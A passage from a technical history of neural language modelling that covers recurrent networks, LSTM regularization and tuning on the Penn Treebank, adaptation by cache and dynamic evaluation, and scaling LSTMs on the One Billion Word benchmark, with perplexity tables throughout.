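These tests did not show how much of the gain older techniques could have provided. Mikolov and colleagues answered this question in 2011 by comparing many researchers' results on the Penn Treebank. Their comparison included class models, grammar-based models, random forests (averages of many randomized decision trees) and several kinds of neural network.

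| Model | Alone | With Kneser-Ney 5-gram | With 5-gram and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 141.2 | – | – |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram and cache | 125.7 | – | – |
| Feedforward network | 140.2 | 116.7 | 106.6 |
| Recurrent network | 124.7 | 105.7 | 97.5 |
| Recurrent network, adapting | 123.2 | 102.7 | 98.0 |
| More than 20 recurrent networks | 102.1 | 95.5 | 89.4 |
| Full combination | 83.5 | – | – |

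One recurrent network alone was barely better than the 5-gram with a simple cache, but adding it to that baseline lowered entropy by 0.37 bits, so most of what it had learned was missing from the baseline. The recurrent network's advantage over the feedforward network shrank only from 0.14 bits to 0.13 when a cache was added. Mikolov concluded that the recurrent network's gain came from representing short contexts better, since vanishing gradients make it hard to learn patterns that span several sentences. Adaptation duplicates the cache's effect, so it helps when the network is mixed with a plain 5-gram but not when the 5-gram already has a cache.

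Another experiment in Mikolov's thesis shows one way recurrent networks represent contexts better than n-grams. Mikolov added two random bits to every token in the Penn Treebank, in effect splitting each word into four that looked unrelated. Even a perfect model would need two more bits per word to predict the random bits. The 5-gram needed 2.99 more bits per word and a recurrent network 2.52. The network recovered about half of the lost similarity between words, although neither the spelling nor the counts showed it directly.

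### Why mixtures beat single models

Averaging models' predictions helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.1. Each has a perplexity of 100 on the pair. Their average gives both words 0.0505, for a perplexity of about 20. A very low probability adds many bits to the loss, and averaging it with a better guess removes most of them. The loss of an equal mixture is never higher than the average loss of its members, and the two are equal if the members always agree.

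Recurrent networks start training from random weights and reach different solutions, so mixing their predictions helps even when they share the same design. Mixing more than 20 networks, with 200 to 400 hidden units each, lowered entropy by 0.29 bits compared with a single network. Four or five networks were enough for most of the gain. The rest took much more computation, because each extra network had to be trained and run separately.

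In the full combination, the fixed and adapting recurrent networks together had 63% of the weight. The random forest had 11%, and three other models had about 8% each: the 5-gram with a cache, a model that used context across sentence boundaries, and a neural model with grammatical information. Feedforward networks, the log-bilinear model, word classes and maximum entropy all had a weight of zero.

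A weight of zero in the combination means only that the other models already supplied the same information. The feedforward network saved 0.27 bits when added to the 5-gram, but nothing once the recurrent networks were included. The plain 5-gram also received zero weight, because both the cache model and the random forest contained n-gram estimates.

A large weight can also overstate a model's importance to the combination. Removing all the recurrent networks raised perplexity from 83.5 to 92.0, an increase in cross-entropy of only 0.14 bits per word, so the other techniques together could replace much of what the recurrent networks provided. The recurrent networks achieved a similar result with fewer kinds of model. Combined with only the 5-gram and cache, they reached a perplexity of 86.2, and adding all the remaining models reduced cross-entropy by just 0.05 bits per word.

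Mikolov's thesis repeats these perplexities but describes the mixture weights as tuned on the validation text. According to the 2011 paper, Mikolov and colleagues tuned them on the test text because some validation results were missing. That would favour the combination only slightly, because a handful of weights cannot fit 82,000 words closely. Mikolov and colleagues also tested a mixture that set its weights from the test words it had already predicted. With some extra adapting networks, it reached a perplexity of 79.4, compared with 80.5 for fixed weights. The 79.4 result is 44% below the plain 5-gram and 37% below the 5-gram with a cache.

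### Training on larger corpora

Recurrent networks were slow to train, and the most complex ones of 2010 took several weeks on 6.4 million words. In 2011, Mikolov's group introduced three changes that made it practical to train on larger corpora.

The first change applied predictive clustering to the output layer, so the network predicts a class and then a word within that class. Each class covers about the same share of the running text. With 20 classes, "the" fills one by itself, while the last ones contain thousands of rare words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 100 classes, the network calculates 100 class scores and about 100 word scores on average, instead of scoring all 10,000 words.

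On the Penn Treebank, this cut a training pass from 154 minutes to 9 but raised perplexity from 123 to 136. "Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model" describes this as a small loss of accuracy. The loss was 0.15 bits per word, about three-quarters of the network's advantage over the 5-gram. When the network was mixed with the 5-gram, the loss was 0.10 bits.

In *Strategies for Training Large Scale Neural Network Language Models*, Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) split about 400 million words of mostly news text into 560 chunks, trained a bigram model on each, and measured how well it predicted the development text. They discarded the worst chunks and ordered the rest so that the most relevant came last in training. A network with 80 hidden units trained this way reached a perplexity of 183, compared with 204 for sentences in random order and 193 for the original order.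 Later text has more influence on the final weights, so much of the gain probably comes from adapting the network to the test domain.

The third change was to train the network jointly with a maximum-entropy model. Weights for the preceding one and two words feed directly into the output scores, alongside the hidden layer. There are too many possible word sequences to store a weight for each, so a hash function assigns them to positions in an array of a billion weights. When sequences share a position, the most frequent one largely determines the weight. Only a few of these weights are active for any prediction, so they add little computation.

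| Model | Alone | With Kneser-Ney 4-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 4-gram | 140 | – |
| Maximum entropy only | 157 | – |
| Recurrent, 80 units | 183 | 127 |
| Recurrent, 80 units, with maximum entropy | 123 | 113 |
| Recurrent, 320 units | 138 | 113 |
| Recurrent, 640 units | 116 | 102 |

The direct weights learn common word sequences, leaving the hidden layer free to learn patterns that n-grams miss. As a result, a network with 80 hidden units and direct weights did as well in the mixture as one with 320 hidden units and no direct weights. The direct weights and hidden layer had to be trained jointly, because mixing separately trained models gave much worse results.

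The 4-gram baseline may have been somewhat weak. It kept only 54 million n-grams from about 400 million words, while a 5-gram model that Mikolov trained on 37 million words without cutoffs had 68 million. The baseline had evidently lost many rare n-grams, which hurts Kneser-Ney models, so the networks would probably have had a smaller advantage over a full 4-gram model.

### Whether the advantage grew with more text

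Goodman had found that most improvements over n-grams shrink as the training text grows. In the 2011 comparison, Mikolov and colleagues found that the improvement from recurrent networks on the *Wall Street Journal* task increased with more training text.

| Training words | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | With recurrent network | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223,000 | 415 | 333 | 0.32 |
| 675,000 | 390 | 298 | 0.39 |
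| 2.2 million | 331 | 251 | 0.40 |
| 6.4 million | 283 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 37 million | 212 | 133 | 0.67 |

The perplexities are not comparable with those of 2010, because the 5-gram trained on 6.4 million words scored 221 then and 283 in this experiment. But in both experiments the entropy reduction is 0.50 bits at that size, and it grows with the amount of training data.

Mikolov's thesis adds the condition that the hidden layer also grow with the training text. When Mikolov kept it at 20 or 80 units and trained on up to 400 million words in random order, the networks' advantage over n-grams shrank. A small network has to use its few units for common patterns that a large n-gram table already stores. Joint training with a maximum entropy model slowed the decline but did not stop it.

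Keeping the advantage therefore required more computation per word as well as more words. Increasing the hidden layer from 80 to 640 units multiplies the computation for scoring words by 8 and for updating the state by 64. Mikolov considered networks with thousands of units intractable on very large corpora, but Chelba and colleagues still got their best result on the One Billion Word benchmark in 2013 with a recurrent network.

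## LSTMs on a small fixed corpus, 2012 to 2017

After 2011, researchers still usually tested new recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank, using the same training text and vocabulary. By the end of 2017, the perplexity of a single network that did not adapt to the test text had fallen from 124.7 to 54.4, a drop of 1.2 bits per word. Most of these networks were LSTMs, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997 to overcome vanishing gradients.

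### How the forget gate preserves a signal

A simple recurrent network recomputes its whole hidden state at every word. An LSTM also has a list of memory cells, c, which it updates by multiplication and addition. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, give the usual equations, shown here without their constant terms:

f = σ(W_f x + U_f h(t−1))

i = σ(W_i x + U_i h(t−1))

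o = σ(W_o x + U_o h(t−1))

g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h(t−1))

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

x is the current word's vector, h(t−1) is the layer's previous output, σ is the logistic sigmoid, and the W's and U's are weights. The forget gate f controls how much of a cell's old content stays, the input gate i controls how much of the new candidate g enters, and the output gate o controls how much the cell outputs. Each gate has one value between 0 and 1 for every cell. For example, if a cell holds 0.8 and f = 0.95, i = 0.1, g = 0.5 and o = 0.6, its new content is 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81 and its output is 0.6 × tanh(0.81), or 0.40.

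If the input gate stays near zero, a cell's content shrinks only by the factor f at each word. During training, the error signal that travels back along the cell shrinks by the same factor.

| Forget gate | Signal left after 20 words | After 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The first row matches the simple network with a recurrent weight of 2, whose signal at least halves at every step. An LSTM can learn to hold its forget gate near 1 while information is useful and close it afterwards. The 1997 design had no forget gate and fixed the factor at 1, so the network could not clear its cells. Errors also travel back through h, where they can still explode, so Zaremba and colleagues limited the length of the gradient.

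### The first gain over simple recurrent networks

Sundermeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2012), in *LSTM Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, replaced the units of a simple recurrent network with LSTM units without changing the rest of the model. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell by about 8%, or 0.12 bits per word, across the sizes they tried.

An LSTM has more parameters than a simple network with the same number of units. With 150 units, the LSTM had 7.6 million parameters and the simple network had 3.0 million. But enlarging the simple network to 350 units and 7.1 million parameters brought no significant improvement, so the LSTM's larger size does not explain its gain.

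Sundermeyer and colleagues gave the networks one sentence at a time, about 21 words on average, so the LSTM's early advantage came from words within the same sentence rather than from longer memory. Joining two sentences helped the LSTM slightly, and joining many made it worse.

### Dropout

An LSTM with many units can memorize much of a training text this small. The best LSTM that Zaremba and colleagues trained without regularization had only 200 units per layer and reached a perplexity of 114.5. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) reports higher perplexities for larger unregularized networks, 121.7 with 650 units and 127.4 with 1,500.

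Dropout randomly sets some of a network's values to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. It worked well in feedforward networks but disrupted the memory of recurrent ones. If each step drops a value with probability 0.5, its chance of surviving 20 steps is about one in a million.

Zaremba and colleagues solved this by applying dropout only to the non-recurrent connections, which lead from the word vector to the first layer, from each layer to the next, and from the last layer to the softmax. In a two-layer network, information from a word passes through dropout three times before it reaches a prediction, however many words lie between them. With this change, the network with 650 units reached a perplexity of 82.7, and the network with 1,500 units reached 78.4.

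The drop in perplexity from 114.5 to 78.4 equals 0.55 bits per word, slightly more than all the later improvements to single, non-adapting networks in this period combined. It also required a network with 66 million parameters instead of 4.65 million, and 55 passes through the training text instead of 13. Dropout let one large network slightly outperform the average of ten small unregularized networks, which reached 80.0.

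Gal and Ghahramani extended dropout to the recurrent connections by choosing one random mask and keeping it for every word in a training sequence. They justified this with a Bayesian argument. If dropout amounts to sampling from the plausible values of the weights, and a recurrent network uses the same weights at every word, then the sample should stay the same. They also dropped words from the input, removing every occurrence of a word together. "The dog and the cat" might lose "dog" or both occurrences of "the", but never only one "the".

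For the 1,500-unit network, these changes lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 75.2, a drop of 0.06 bits per word. Averaging the trained network's predictions under 1,000 random masks lowered it further, to 73.4, but required running the network 1,000 times.

The fixed mask is probably not the main reason for the gain. Gal and Ghahramani also tuned the dropout rates and added a penalty on large weights, which Zaremba's group had not used. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) reports little practical difference in LSTMs between fixed masks and masks that change at every word. In *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016), Stanislau Semeniuta and colleagues proposed dropping only the updates to the memory cells, which leaves the cells' stored content intact. Later tests found no consistent difference between that method and Gal and Ghahramani's.

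Dropping words from the input may have mattered more. When Gal and Ghahramani added word dropout to a rival method that applied dropout to the memory cells, the large network's perplexity fell from 118.7 to 86.0. The word vectors hold a large share of the parameters, and earlier methods had done nothing to keep them from overfitting.

### Tying the input and output vectors

A neural language model has two vectors for each word, one for the input and one for the output layer. With 10,000 words and 1,500 units, each set of vectors has 15 million numbers, so the two sets make up nearly half of the large LSTM's 66 million parameters. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) used a single set for both, which is called weight tying. Mnih and Hinton had shared vectors in the same way in their log-bilinear model but had not tested what the sharing contributed.

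In an untied network, an input vector changes only when its word occurs in the input, so the vectors of rare words get little training. Every output vector changes at each prediction, because the softmax raises the score of the correct word and lowers all the others. Tying uses the same vectors for input and output, so the input vectors get these updates too.

| Large LSTM with dropout | Parameters | Training perplexity | Test perplexity |
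|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors | 66 million | 37.8 | 78.4 |
| Tied vectors | 51 million | 48.5 | 74.3 |

Weight tying worsened the network's fit to the training text by 0.36 bits per word but improved its fit to the test text by 0.08 bits, as expected of a method that reduces overfitting.

*Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (Inan, Khosravi and Socher, 2016) reached the same design from theory. Inan and colleagues changed the training target so that when the next word is "Tuesday", words with similar vectors, such as "Wednesday", also get some credit. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that this target pushes the output vectors into the space that the input vectors span, so the network can use one set for both. With both changes, a network of 51 million parameters reached a perplexity of 68.5. Press and Wolf's tied network of the same size, with Gal and Ghahramani's dropout,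 had 73.2. Inan and colleagues found that tying alone accounted for most of the improvement in large networks, so much of the 0.10-bit difference may come from training details.

Tying became standard in small and medium-sized transformers, but many large ones no longer use it. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) suggests a likely reason: the input and output vectors make up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, 73.4% in a model with 70 million parameters but about 9.2% in one with 2.8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 tie their vectors, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B do not.

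### New recurrent cells

The recurrent highway network, introduced by Julian Zilly and colleagues in 2016, changes the recurrent unit so that it updates its state several times for each word, with gates that let part of the state pass through each update unchanged. In *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), raising the number of updates per word from 1 to 10 improved perplexity, even though the state had to shrink from 1,275 units to 830 to keep the number of parameters at 32 million. With tied vectors and a smaller weight penalty, the best network reached a perplexity of 65.4, which is 0.16 bits per word better than the tied LSTM's 73.2.

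In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used a neural network to design recurrent cells. Each design received a reward that rose as its validation perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell. Zoph and Le then took the best cell and searched a grid of learning rates, starting weights and dropout rates. The cell reached a perplexity of 64.0 with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million. It ran more than twice as fast as the recurrent highway network, which updates its state ten times per word.

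### Dropping weights and averaging them

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, went back to an ordinary LSTM with three layers and 24 million parameters, and reached a perplexity of 57.3. They called the model AWD-LSTM, for averaged SGD and weight-dropped LSTM.

Weight dropping sets a random half of the recurrent weights (the U's in the equations) to zero, instead of zeroing the values that pass through them. This happens once before each training sequence, so fast standard LSTM code still works.

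Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training method, estimates the gradient from a small sample of text and uses it to update the weights. Because the estimates are noisy, the weights keep jumping around a good solution. If the best value of a weight is 2.0, the last few steps might give 2.3, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.7. Averaged SGD returns their mean, 1.975, instead of the last value. Averaging too early includes poor weights from the start of training, so Merity and colleagues began it only after validation perplexity had stopped improving for several passes.

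They also removed each part of the recipe in turn.

| Removed from AWD-LSTM | Test perplexity | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | – |
| Weight dropping | 68.9 | 0.27 |
| Word vectors smaller than the hidden layers | 65.6 | 0.20 |
| Averaged SGD | 63.7 | 0.15 |
| Dropout of whole words | 62.7 | 0.13 |
| Penalty on large weights | 61.0 | 0.09 |
| Penalties on large or fast-changing outputs | 60.3 | 0.07 |
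| Training sequences of varying length | 58.9 | 0.04 |
| Second round of averaged training | 58.8 | 0.04 |

Some of these losses may be overstated, because removing one part can change the best settings for the others. Nearly all the parts limit overfitting, and none changes the LSTM equations.

### The limit of a single softmax

The last static improvement came from the output layer. The softmax layer scores each word by taking the dot product of the context vector and the word's vector. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that this restricts the predictions a network can make, however good its recurrent layers are.

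The restriction is easiest to see when each vector is a single number. Suppose three words have the vectors 1, 0 and −1. The first and third words get the same probability only if the context vector is 0, and then the second word gets that probability too. No context vector can make the first and third words likely and the second unlikely.

Longer vectors loosen this restriction but do not remove it. The true log probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every word. If the vectors have d numbers, a softmax can reproduce the table only if the table's rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows, is at most d + 1. Typical networks had a few hundred numbers per vector, while the rank could be as high as 10,000, the number of words in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues argued that natural language has a high rank because subtle differences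 in context change the predictions, but they could not prove it.

Their remedy computes several softmaxes with different context vectors and averages the probabilities:

P(w | context) = π₁ P₁(w | context) + … + π_K P_K(w | context)

The network calculates the weights π from the context, and they add up to 1. In the example, an equal mixture of two softmaxes with context vectors 3 and −3 gives the three words probabilities of 0.476, 0.047 and 0.476.

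Yang and colleagues added 15 softmaxes to AWD-LSTM and shrank other parts to keep the model at 22 million parameters. Without the second round of training, perplexity fell from 57.3 to 54.4, or 0.07 bits. They also tested a control with the same number of parameters, which kept the rank limit by averaging the context vectors before a single softmax.

| Output layer | Measured rank of predictions | Test perplexity |
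|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 58.95 |
| Averaged context vectors, one softmax | 280 | 57.55 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 9,981 | 55.97 |

About half of the gain remains when the mixture is compared with the control. In a separate test on characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the limit to matter, the mixture did not improve results. Both findings support the rank explanation. The mixture took 1.9 times as long to train with equal batch sizes, and 2.8 times as long with each model's best settings.

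### The static scores in order

The following perplexities are for networks that had no cache and whose weights stayed fixed during the test. The 2013 result is from an LSTM that Alex Graves trained. Where sources disagree about the number of parameters, the table gives the figure that matches the network's dimensions.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Single or ensemble | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
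| 2011 | Simple recurrent network | 6 million | Single | 124.7 |
| 2013 | LSTM (Graves) | – | Single | 117 |
| 2014 | LSTM without dropout | 4.65 million | Single | 114.5 |
| 2014 | LSTM without dropout | 4.65 million each | Ensemble of 10 | 80.0 |
| 2014 | LSTM with non-recurrent dropout | 66 million | Single | 78.4 |
| 2014 | LSTM with non-recurrent dropout | 66 million each | Ensemble of 38 | 68.7 |
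| 2015 | LSTM with recurrent dropout | 66 million | Single | 75.2 |
| 2015 | The same, 1,000 masks averaged | 66 million | Single | 73.4 |
| 2015 | The same, 1,000 masks averaged | 66 million each | Ensemble of 10 | 68.7 |
| 2016 | LSTM with recurrent dropout and tied vectors | 51 million | Single | 73.2 |
| 2016 | The same, with similarity target | 51 million | Single | 68.5 |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network, tied | 23 million | Single | 65.4 |
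| 2016 | Cell from architecture search, tied | 25 million | Single | 64.0 |
| 2016 | Cell from architecture search, tied | 54 million | Single | 62.4 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM, tied | 24 million | Single | 57.3 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 22 million | Single | 54.4 |

An ensemble of 38 LSTMs reached a perplexity of 68.7 in 2014, and single networks took about two years to match it. The progress in that time was largely in efficiency, since one network with 51 million parameters could now do the work of 38 networks with about 2.5 billion in total.

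### Adapting to the test text

Two methods lowered these scores further by using test words that the model had already predicted. Neither method uses later words, but the resulting scores measure something different from the static scores, because the model keeps learning during the test.

Mikolov's group used dynamic evaluation in 2010, and Ben Krause and colleagues refined it. Their version updates the model's weights once after each short segment of text. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), they argue that recurrent networks often fail to exploit new patterns that recur in a text, although their hidden state summarizes the recent past. Krause's group later applied the method to transformers in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019).

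*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016), by Edouard Grave and colleagues, describes a neural cache that can be added to a trained network without changing its weights. The cache stores the network's recent hidden states, each with the word that followed. When the current state resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of that word. The program then interpolates the cache's prediction with the network's own. Unlike in a simple n-gram cache, a word's probability also depends on whether it occurred in a similar context.

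WikiText-2, a smaller relative of WikiText-103 with about 2 million training words and a vocabulary of 33,278, provides a useful comparison.

| Model and method | Penn Treebank, before and after | Bits saved | WikiText-2, before and after | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave's LSTM, neural cache | 82.3 to 72.1 | 0.19 | 99.3 to 68.9 | 0.53 |
| AWD-LSTM, neural cache | 57.3 to 52.8 | 0.12 | 65.8 to 52.0 | 0.34 |
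| AWD-LSTM, dynamic evaluation | 57.3 to 51.1 | 0.17 | 65.8 to 44.3 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of softmaxes, dynamic evaluation | 54.4 to 47.7 | 0.19 | 61.5 to 40.7 | 0.60 |

Adaptation saved 0.19 bits per word in the model with the period's lowest Penn Treebank perplexity, 47.7, more than twice what the mixture of softmaxes saved. Adaptation helps more on WikiText-2, probably because its larger vocabulary keeps many names that recur within an article. Merity and colleagues found that the cache saved most on the unknown-word token, followed by "Meridian", which occurred 161 times in the validation text, and names such as "Churchill". It made very common words such as "of" and "the" slightly harder to predict.

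In 2011, adding a simple cache to a Kneser-Ney 5-gram reduced cross-entropy on the Penn Treebank by 0.17 bits per word. Dynamic evaluation reduced an LSTM's cross-entropy by as much in 2017, so even the best LSTMs of that year had not learned to make full use of recent words.

### Equal tuning for old and new designs

Each new design had its own code, training recipe and amount of tuning, so the scores in the main table do not show which part of a model caused an improvement. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the cell from architecture search. They limited each design to 10 or 24 million parameters and used the same automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the dropout rates, the weight penalty and the division of parameters between word vectors and recurrent layers.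 Tuning a four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 training runs.

The table gives the best test result for each design. The published LSTM is the tied network with 51 million parameters.

| Design | Published, Penn Treebank | Tuned, 10 million | Tuned, 24 million | Tuned on WikiText-2, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 73.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Cell from architecture search | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
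| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 75.6 |

With equal tuning, the LSTM had the lowest perplexity in every comparison in the table, each time by more than 1.0 points, the difference that Melis and colleagues treated as reliable. Repeated runs with different random starting weights varied by about 0.4 points.

In published results, the recurrent highway network was 0.16 bits ahead of the LSTM, and the cell found by architecture search was 0.19 bits ahead. In the tuned comparison at 24 million parameters, they were 0.09 and 0.03 bits behind, respectively. The gains credited to architecture had therefore come mostly from comparing a carefully tuned new model with an older LSTM result. Tuning and regularization improved the LSTM by 0.33 bits, with less than half the parameters of the older LSTM. They improved the highway network by only 0.07 bits, presumably because its designers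 had already tuned it well.

Melis and colleagues conceded that their set-up might favour LSTMs. They gave the highway network five updates per word, while the best published version used ten, and they tested the searched cell on these two corpora with only one layer. They also modified the standard LSTM by capping the input gate, which kept the cell values between −1 and 1, and by adding shortcuts between layers. But removing the cap changed the one-layer result only from 59.6 to 58.9. On a character-level corpus, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally well and the searched cell did worse, so its design may have been fitted too closely to the Penn Treebank.

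Settings do not transfer well between corpora or models. An LSTM that Melis and colleagues had tuned on the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2. When Yang's group trained AWD-LSTM with the settings they had chosen for the mixture of softmaxes, its perplexity rose from 58.95 to 74.86. This increase of 0.34 bits per word is larger than any advantage claimed for a new recurrent cell.

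A better cell may still exist. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) describes a faster search that found a cell with a perplexity just below 56.4, more than 6 points better than Zoph and Le's, and attributes the gain to the cell's design. However, this is only about one point better than AWD-LSTM's 57.3. There is stronger evidence that the mixture of softmaxes is a real improvement in architecture, because Yang and colleagues started from a strong baseline, matched the number of parameters and included a control.

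Melis and colleagues did not include a simple recurrent network, so their results do not show how much the LSTM itself contributed to the fall in perplexity since 2011. The best direct evidence is still the 0.12 bits that Sundermeyer and colleagues measured.

### What a fixed training text isolates

The training text never changed, so the 1.2 bits saved between 2011 and 2017 came from better use of scarce data and from more computing. The unregularized LSTM of 2014 was trained for 13 passes through the text, or about 12 million word predictions. AWD-LSTM had five times as many parameters and was trained for 750 passes, or about 700 million predictions, before its second round of training. Without dropout and the other regularizers, so many passes would have led to severe overfitting, so the better methods and the extra computing depended on each other. These figures exclude the computing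 used for tuning, which most papers did not report.

The small corpus also limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Preventing overfitting helps when a network reads the same 930,000 words hundreds of times, but it helps much less when the text is so large that the network rarely rereads any of it. Dropout produced the largest gain on the Penn Treebank, but Yang and colleagues left it out when they trained LSTMs on the One Billion Word benchmark because it did not help.

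## Neural models on corpora of a hundred million words and more

On the Penn Treebank, the main obstacle for large networks was overfitting. The One Billion Word benchmark has almost 900 times as much text, and the main limit is usually that the network is too small to learn all the patterns. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) argued for testing on large corpora because many ideas that work on small corpora bring no improvement on large ones.

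Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, measured the effect of size by training simple recurrent networks on the benchmark. The networks had a vocabulary of 64,000 words, and each was combined with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram that covered the remaining words.

| Hidden units | Network parameters | Perplexity with 5-gram | Bits saved by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
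| None (5-gram only) | – | 66.9 | – |
| 128 | 16 million | 60.8 | – |
| 256 | 33 million | 57.3 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 66 million | 53.2 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 132 million | 48.9 | 0.12 |
| 2,048 | 266 million | 45.2 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 541 million | 42.4 | 0.09 |

Each doubling of the hidden layer lowered cross-entropy by about 0.1 bits per word, with no sign of overfitting. A network's size also limits how much text it can use. On a separate corpus of 8 billion words, the network with 2,048 units stopped improving after about 4 billion.

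### The baselines of 2013

Chelba and colleagues published the benchmark with results for several models. The best single model had a perplexity of 51.3, compared with 67.6 for the unpruned Kneser-Ney 5-gram, a difference of 0.40 bits per word. It combined a recurrent network of 1,024 hidden units with a maximum-entropy model that used long word sequences and the previous 15 words regardless of order, so the result doesn't show how well the recurrent network would do alone. Jozefowicz and colleagues list a perplexity of 68.3 for a later recurrent network with 2,048 units and no n-gram features, slightly worse than the 5-gram.

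Interpolating all the models lowered perplexity to 43.8, another 0.23 bits. Chelba and colleagues tuned the weights on held-out text.

| Model | Perplexity alone | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, with maximum entropy | 51.3 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent, 512 units, with maximum entropy | 54.5 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent, 256 units, with maximum entropy | 58.3 | 0.00 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | 0.06 |
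| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 87.9 | 0.20 |
| Maximum-entropy 4-gram | 101.3 | 0.00 |

The recurrent models had 74% of the weight. More surprisingly, Stupid Backoff had over three times the weight of Kneser-Ney, although it was much worse alone. As on the Penn Treebank, the weights are a poor guide to a model's quality. Stupid Backoff uses relative frequencies without any discount and multiplies by a fixed factor when it falls back to a shorter context. Chelba and colleagues noted the result without explaining it. One possible reason is that the recurrent models already contained n-gram features and predicted rare sequences well, so they gained little from careful smoothing. Undiscounted frequencies give higher probabilities to sequences that occurred in training, which may have complemented the other models better.

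### Larger LSTMs

Jozefowicz and colleagues, at Google, used LSTMs without n-gram features. In the model names below, the first number is the number of memory cells in a layer and the second is the size of the layer's output. These two sizes determine the number of recurrent parameters.

| Model | Recurrent parameters | All parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-512-512 | 2.4 million | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
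| LSTM-1024-512 | 4.7 million | 0.82 billion | 48.2 |
| LSTM-2048-512 | 9.4 million | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| LSTM-8192-2048, no dropout | 151 million | 3.3 billion | 37.9 |
| LSTM-8192-2048, 50% dropout | 151 million | 3.3 billion | 32.2 |
| Two-layer LSTM-8192-1024 | 151 million | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |
| The same, with character-based inputs | 151 million | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

Between the first LSTM and the two-layer one, the recurrent parameters grew 64-fold and cross-entropy fell by 0.82 bits per word. This is an average of 0.14 bits per doubling, although the number of layers and the dropout rate also changed. The best single model's cross-entropy was 0.77 bits per word lower than that of the 2013 model with a perplexity of 51.3.

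Some of this gain came from the LSTM design. Jozefowicz and colleagues report that a simple recurrent network of comparable size was about 5 perplexity points worse. At a perplexity near 45, that would be about 0.15 bits, similar to the 0.12 bits that Sundermeyer and colleagues measured on the Penn Treebank.

Overfitting still occurred. Dropout improved the LSTM with an output of 2,048 by 0.24 bits, and even the LSTM-2048-512 overfitted if trained long enough. The largest networks went through the text about 100 times, which gave them many chances to memorize it. Yang and colleagues found no benefit from dropout on the same benchmark, so its value evidently depends on the network and the length of training.

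Overfitting was much less severe than on the Penn Treebank, however. With dropout, training perplexity was at most about 6 points below test perplexity, or roughly 0.3 bits per word for a model with a perplexity near 30. The large Penn Treebank LSTM of 2014 had a gap of more than 1 bit, even with dropout. Reducing the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words narrowed the gap on the large corpus, which suggests that the networks were memorizing rare words in particular.

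### Projection, sampling and spelling

Three techniques made networks of this size practical. The first, the projection layer, separates the size of the memory from the size of the output. An ordinary LSTM outputs one value per memory cell. Here a matrix P condenses these values into a shorter list:

h(t) = P (o × tanh(c(t)))

In the two-layer model, each layer has 8,192 cells but projects their output down to 1,024 values. The softmax needs a vector of that length for each of 793,471 words, so the projection cuts the softmax parameters from 6.5 billion to 0.8 billion. It also shortens the inputs to the gates, which reduces the number of weights in the second layer from 537 million to 75 million.

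Importance sampling cut the computation in the softmax output layer about 100-fold during training. At each step, the program drew 8,192 random "noise" words and used them for all 2,560 predictions in the step. The network had to distinguish the correct word from these noise words instead of from the entire vocabulary.

The method subtracts the logarithm of each word's sampling probability from its score, because otherwise the words drawn most often would have too much influence. For example, if "the" is drawn with a probability of 0.05 and "senator" with a probability of 0.0001, and their scores are equal, each draw of "senator" counts 500 times as much as a draw of "the", which makes up for its being drawn less often.

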